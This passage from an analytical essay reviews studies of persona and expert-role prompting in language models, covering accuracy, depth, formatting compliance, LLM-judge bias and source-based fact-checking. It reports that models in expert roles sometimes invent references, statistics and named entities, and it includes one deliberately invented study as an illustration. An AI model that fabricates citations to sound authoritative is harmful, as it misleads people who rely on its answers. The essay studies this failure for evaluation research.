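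GPT-5 got perfect scores in every role. Suresh wanted the model to simulate each role, so he treats this as a failure, which he calls "contextual collapse", but the same scores are ideal for someone who wants the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did less well by either standard. It made more mistakes in the high-status roles, whereas real students from high-status families tend to do better on the SAT.

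Some studies assign a role to make the model act as if it knows less. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to predict how hard exam questions would be for students. Playing a weak student raised GPT-4.1's score for identifying hard questions from 0.19 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same role made most models worse at identifying easy questions, and the overall effects of personas were mixed.

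Some prompts don't make clear which request the user means:

"You are my grandmother, who swears by home remedies. I've just burned my hand. Should I put butter on it?"

A user who asks a model playing a grandmother how to treat a fresh burn will probably act on the reply. The prompt is therefore better understood as a request for a correct answer than for a simulation, which might recommend butter. The model can keep the grandmother's voice and still be right: "No butter, love. Hold it under cool running water." Butter would be the better answer if the user had asked what the grandmother would have said, or wanted a line for a novel.

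If the user added "stay in character whatever happens", the two readings would be closer to equally plausible. The model could then give the grandmother's opinion and add the correct advice outside the role, because misleading someone who has a burn is worse than breaking character.

Gupta and colleagues' prompts are borderline in the same way, because the system prompt asks for the persona's abilities while the user message asks for the answer to an exam question. The instruction about abilities would justify wrong answers in law or college physics for a persona such as a ten-year-old, but not for a physically disabled person, because physical disability implies nothing about what someone knows. The model's assumption that a physically disabled person would know less came from a stereotype, not from the prompt.

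Users can ask for correct answers in a particular voice, but this doesn't reliably work. Gupta and colleagues tried an instruction to treat the role as being as competent as any human, which narrowed one of their two accuracy gaps and widened the other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried prompts meant to protect accuracy, but these worked only in the two largest models they tested.

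## Expert roles in open-ended answers

People often ask chatbots for explanations, plans or advice, and these answers can't be graded by checking a multiple-choice letter. Giving the model an expert role often visibly changes such answers, and LLM judges tend to rate them as more expert, but there is much less evidence that they are more accurate.

Suppose someone asks why bread rises. A plain answer might be that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. A model told to answer as a food scientist might add that gluten forms the network that holds the gas, and that a 2019 study measured a 37 percent increase in volume. The point about gluten is true and adds depth. The study is made up for this example, but it would make the answer sound even better informed, and a reader would have to look it up to find out that it was false.

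An answer in an expert's voice usually contains more claims than a plain one. It can contain more true claims and more false ones, and the central point may be equally correct in both versions.

### ExpertPrompting and its judged gains

Much of the early enthusiasm for expert roles came from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 was first given a request and three sample descriptions of experts, and wrote a paragraph about the person best suited to answer. It then answered the request with that paragraph placed before it. The researchers deleted openings such as "As a physicist" from the answers.

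Given a request to describe the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of a physicist who could explain the nucleus of protons and neutrons, the electrons in their shells and the strong nuclear force. This description already contains most of the answer. In one of the samples the model imitated, written for a request to list the effects of deforestation, the environmental scientist already knows about lost habitats, greenhouse gases and soil erosion. The model therefore outlines its answer before writing it, and the outline may help more than the role. A fair control would contain the same outline without the expert.

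GPT-4 then compared answers to 500 requests. It rated the expert answer higher 48.5 percent of the time and the plain answer higher 23 percent of the time. But it was told to combine helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail in one score, so the ratings don't show which of these improved. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words to the plain answers' 108. In the example about the atom, the expert answer is no more correct than the plain one. It adds isotopes and the strong force but leaves out how many electrons a shell can hold.

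*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) measured the method's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks instead. The average gain was about 1 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The two results are compatible because a judge can prefer an answer for its detail even if its conclusion is no more likely to be right.

### Depth against clarity

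Separate scores for each quality are more informative than one overall preference. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question under four conditions:

- a neutral instruction with no role;
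- a general expert role, such as "You are an expert economist";
- the role prompt, out of 38 prepared ones, whose text most resembled the question;
- a role prompt that Google's Gemini Flash picked from a shortlist of the most similar ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which condition had produced them. The table leaves out relevance and time-sensitive correctness, which changed little.

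| Condition | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Most similar role | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 | 4.349 |
| Role picked by Gemini | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

The general expert role did not change judged accuracy. The best method of choosing a role raised depth by 0.285 points and lowered clarity by 0.346, while accuracy was slightly lower than without a role. The changes in depth and clarity nearly cancel out, so they are hard to see in the overall averages.

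Some of the clarity was lost because Xiao and colleagues designed the 38 role prompts to encourage professional terminology. But the one-sentence general expert role also increased depth and reduced clarity, though by less.

The role's effect on the overall average depended on the type of question. Three quarters of the questions were advisory, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. On these, answers scored 4.403 with the role Gemini picked and 4.376 with no role. The rest were conceptual, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. On these, answers scored 4.319 with the picked role and 4.435 with no role, a loss about four times as large as the gain on advisory questions. An answer full of caveats and warning signs may help someone with chest pain, but someone who wants to understand inflation has to read past them.

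Roles also did better in medicine and psychology than in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because questions in those fields are more often requests for advice. If so, the differences by field and by question type may reflect the same effect. These breakdowns average all the scores, so they don't show whether accuracy rose on advisory questions. The questions were also synthetic, and only one model answered them.

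### Eight models on tasks from real users

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, started from conversations in which real users had assigned a role and then asked for something substantial. The researchers made two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same formatting rules (one to three per request) to both. A rule might forbid commas, set the number of sentences or require a particular closing phrase. Eight models answered, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, also simulated the user in conversations of up to five exchanges.

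The same Qwen model also judged the answers. For each task, the judge had a checklist of three to seven yes-or-no questions for every quality, which a model had written from the version without the role. The share of passes became a score from 1 to 5. Three of the qualities matter most here:

- Expert depth is the degree to which an answer goes beyond a generic explanation, for example by weighing trade-offs and unusual cases.
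- Domain correctness is whether the answer's technical claims, rules and calculations are accurate, in the judge's opinion.
- Non-fabrication is the absence of unsupported specificity, meaning concrete details such as statistics or citations that neither the request nor the conversation supports.

A program checked the formatting rules, and an answer passed only if it followed all of them. The table shows the change when the prompt included the role.

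| Model | Expert depth | Domain correctness | Non-fabrication | Followed all rules (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.31 | −0.12 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.33 | −0.08 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.40 | 0.00 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.45 | −0.03 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.23 | +0.05 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.05 | −17.0 |
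| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −30.1 |

The expert role clearly increased depth in six models, but the changes for Claude and Llama were not significant. The Qwen models gained by far the most, but the judge was also a Qwen model. Even strong recent models showed no common pattern. GPT-5.4 improved on all three judged qualities, while Claude scored lower on domain correctness.

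In one pair, the user wanted Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and adding "as a data scientist" to the prompt raised the answer's depth score from 1.0 to 4.2. With the role, the model named suitable statistical methods, but it also warned that large amounts of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury, a point from medicine rather than data science. The role seems to have made the answer more elaborate in general, which fits the earlier finding that matching the expert's field to the question hardly matters.

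### Why the formatting rules failed

The largest and most consistent effect was a drop of 17 to 30 points in following the rules, and measuring it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For example, one user asked for a regular expression that finds mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the expression. When given the role of an analyst, it also wrote an introduction, a breakdown and a note that the expression contained no commas, and this added text contained four commas.

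The role reduced compliance most for rules about the body of the text, such as length or forbidden words, and less for rules about titles and section labels. The odds of following a rule with the role were about one eighth of the odds without it. Adjusting for answer length barely changed that ratio, so length explains little of the drop, even though longer answers give a model more chances to break a rule.

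A loss this large is surprising when the two prompts differ by only a few words, and Ji and colleagues did not test whether an equally short phrase without a role would have a similar effect. Some loss is plausible, since Luz de Araujo also found that models followed instructions less well when playing a role. The result also strengthens the earlier concern that some measured losses of accuracy come from answers in the wrong format.

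### Statistics and citations without support

In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a short emergency department guideline for treating acute heart failure, with no commas and a title in double angle brackets. Without a role, the model follows both formatting rules but gives a generic answer. In the role of a cardiologist, it describes the clinical signs in more detail, but it breaks the formatting rules and includes a reference that Ji and colleagues mark as fabricated. The non-fabrication score falls from 5.0 to 3.4. Apart from the reference, a doctor might well find the second answer more useful, but the reference could also be their main reason for trusting it.

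The researchers classified 321 such failures by hand, all from answers Qwen3.5-397B gave when prompted with a role. Unsupported statistics made up 32.7 percent, and named people, organizations or other entities made up 25.2 percent. The rest included technical resources, studies and web addresses, which, like statistics and names, make advice sound authoritative and easy to act on.

The classification covers only answers given with a role, so it describes the failures but cannot show that roles caused them. The failures appeared in 7.3 percent of this model's answers. Its average non-fabrication score was almost the same with and without a role, and the difference of 0.03 points was not significant. Some of the 321 details would presumably have appeared without a role.

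Another problem with the non-fabrication score is that refusing a request earns a perfect score. In one extreme case, a user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images, but did not supply the details that the study called for. Without a role, the model declined to write it as requested, and scored 5.0 for non-fabrication and 1.0 for depth. In the role of a medical researcher, it wrote the whole study, including a reference to an article by "Smith" and "Doe" and the signature of a department chief at a medical center. This is the reverse of the refusals in character described earlier. Its non-fabrication score fell to 2.6, and its depth score rose to 5.0.

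The number of exchanges may matter more than the role. For the four Qwen models, the non-fabrication score fell by 7 to 8 percentage points between the first exchange and the second, while scores with and without a role differed by an average of 2.5 points or less. The later scores cover the whole conversation up to that point, so a statistic invented in the first answer also lowers the later scores.

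### Does longer mean less reliable?

Answers with a role were usually longer, so Ji and colleagues tested how much length explained the results. They compared pairs of answers of similar length from the Qwen models and also adjusted for length statistically. After the adjustment, the gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.36 points but remained significant. The small loss in non-fabrication nearly disappeared, shrinking from 0.06 to 0.009 points.

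If the role makes the model write more, and longer answers contain more unsupported details, users still receive those details. The adjustment for length suggests that the role doesn't make the model invent more than it would in an equally long answer without the role. A user who asked for a longer answer without any role would probably run the same risk, and one who kept the role but asked for a short answer might avoid most of it.

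### How far an LLM judge can be trusted on facts

The domain correctness scores in the table depend on the judge, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that roles make models more accurate. The team took 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B and had three other models score them with the same checklists. The table shows the effect of the role according to each judge.

| Judge | Expert depth | Domain correctness | Non-fabrication |
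|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

All four judges rated the answers written with the role as deeper but also as containing more unsupported specifics, though Claude's ratings showed almost no gain in depth. Two judges rated domain correctness slightly higher with the role and two rated it slightly lower for the same answers, so Ji and colleagues treat their result on correctness as specific to their main judge. The effect sizes also vary with the sample. The Qwen judge's ratings showed a gain in depth of 0.96 on the full set and 0.35 on these pairs.

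Three human annotators agreed fairly well with the main judge on domain correctness. But they used the same checklists as the judge, and neither they nor the judge had to look anything up, so their agreement supports the scoring procedure but doesn't show that the answers were true.

An LLM judge that doesn't consult sources can check a claim only against the information it already has, and the features an expert role adds to an answer can mislead it. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 pairs of answers based on TruthfulQA, adding invented citations and academic jargon to the false answer and leaving the true one plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the true answer 78.8 percent of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2 percent, and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51.0 percent, which is close to chance.

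Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The three judges were right 92 to 99 percent of the time in a parallel test, also based on TruthfulQA, where the false answer was merely assertive and the true one hesitant. Citations were far more misleading than a confident tone. An explicit warning about fake authority helped but did not solve the problem, raising Claude's score to 90.6 percent and Gemma's to 74.8 percent.

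A label can have a similar effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), LLM judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as an ordinary person's and then those labelled as a language model's. The label almost never appeared in their explanations. An answer that begins "As a cardiologist" labels itself as an expert's, so removing such openings, as Xu and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution, though it leaves the jargon and citations in place.

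These biases would tend to favour the expert role, yet Xiao and colleagues' judge did not rate its answers as more accurate. A large real gain in their experiment is therefore less likely, but a judge that misses false details could also have missed a loss. Hu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores have the same weakness, since they also came from LLM judges.

### What checking against sources would add

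A better test would look up the claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model splits the answer into short claims, a search collects evidence for each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. Checking the cardiologist's guideline this way could show whether the reference exists and whether published guidance supports the recommendations, which a non-fabrication score cannot do.

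Two basic results are the number of supported claims and the precision, which is the supported share of all claims. Since a one-sentence answer can have perfect precision, researchers often add a measure of completeness. With a target of *K* supported claims,

recall = the smaller of 1 and (supported claims / *K*)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take two invented answers to the same question:

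| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | F1 with *K* = 10 | F1 with *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expert role | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The expert's answer has more true content and four times as many unsupported claims. Its precision is lower, and whether its F1 is higher depends on a target that the researcher chose. An experiment on roles should therefore report both counts, not just a combined score. It also needs a control prompt that asks for an answer of the same length without a role.

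Source checking can also be wrong. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined VeriScore, a program that compares each claim with ten web search results. It agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 84 percent of claims. When both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected, because it rejects true claims when the search finds no support for them. This could understate the accuracy of answers written in an expert role, whose more specialized claims may be harder to find on the web.

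Measured precision also depends on the source used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points. VeriScore gives credit for true statements that have nothing to do with the question, so a role prompt that leads the model to pad its answers could raise the score. It also counts every claim equally, although a wrong dose in a treatment guideline is far more serious than a wrong publication date.

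Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest existing test of expert roles in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*. They applied Xu and colleagues' method to two older models and used a benchmark called FactualityPrompt, in which models continue true or false statements. It measures how often names in the model's text don't appear in a reference source. The table shows this rate, where lower is better.

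| Model | True prompts, no role | True prompts, expert | False prompts, no role | False prompts, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 7.0% | 5.6% | 12.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.0% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 15.3% |

The expert description lowered the rate in two cases and raised it in the other two. On TruthfulQA, where an LLM judge marked the answers, the same descriptions raised ChatGPT's share of true answers from 68.1 to 80.7 percent and Mistral's from 76.0 to 80.3 percent. TruthfulQA counts evasive answers as true, as it did for GPT-3's Professor Smith, and Do and colleagues don't report how many of the true answers were also informative.
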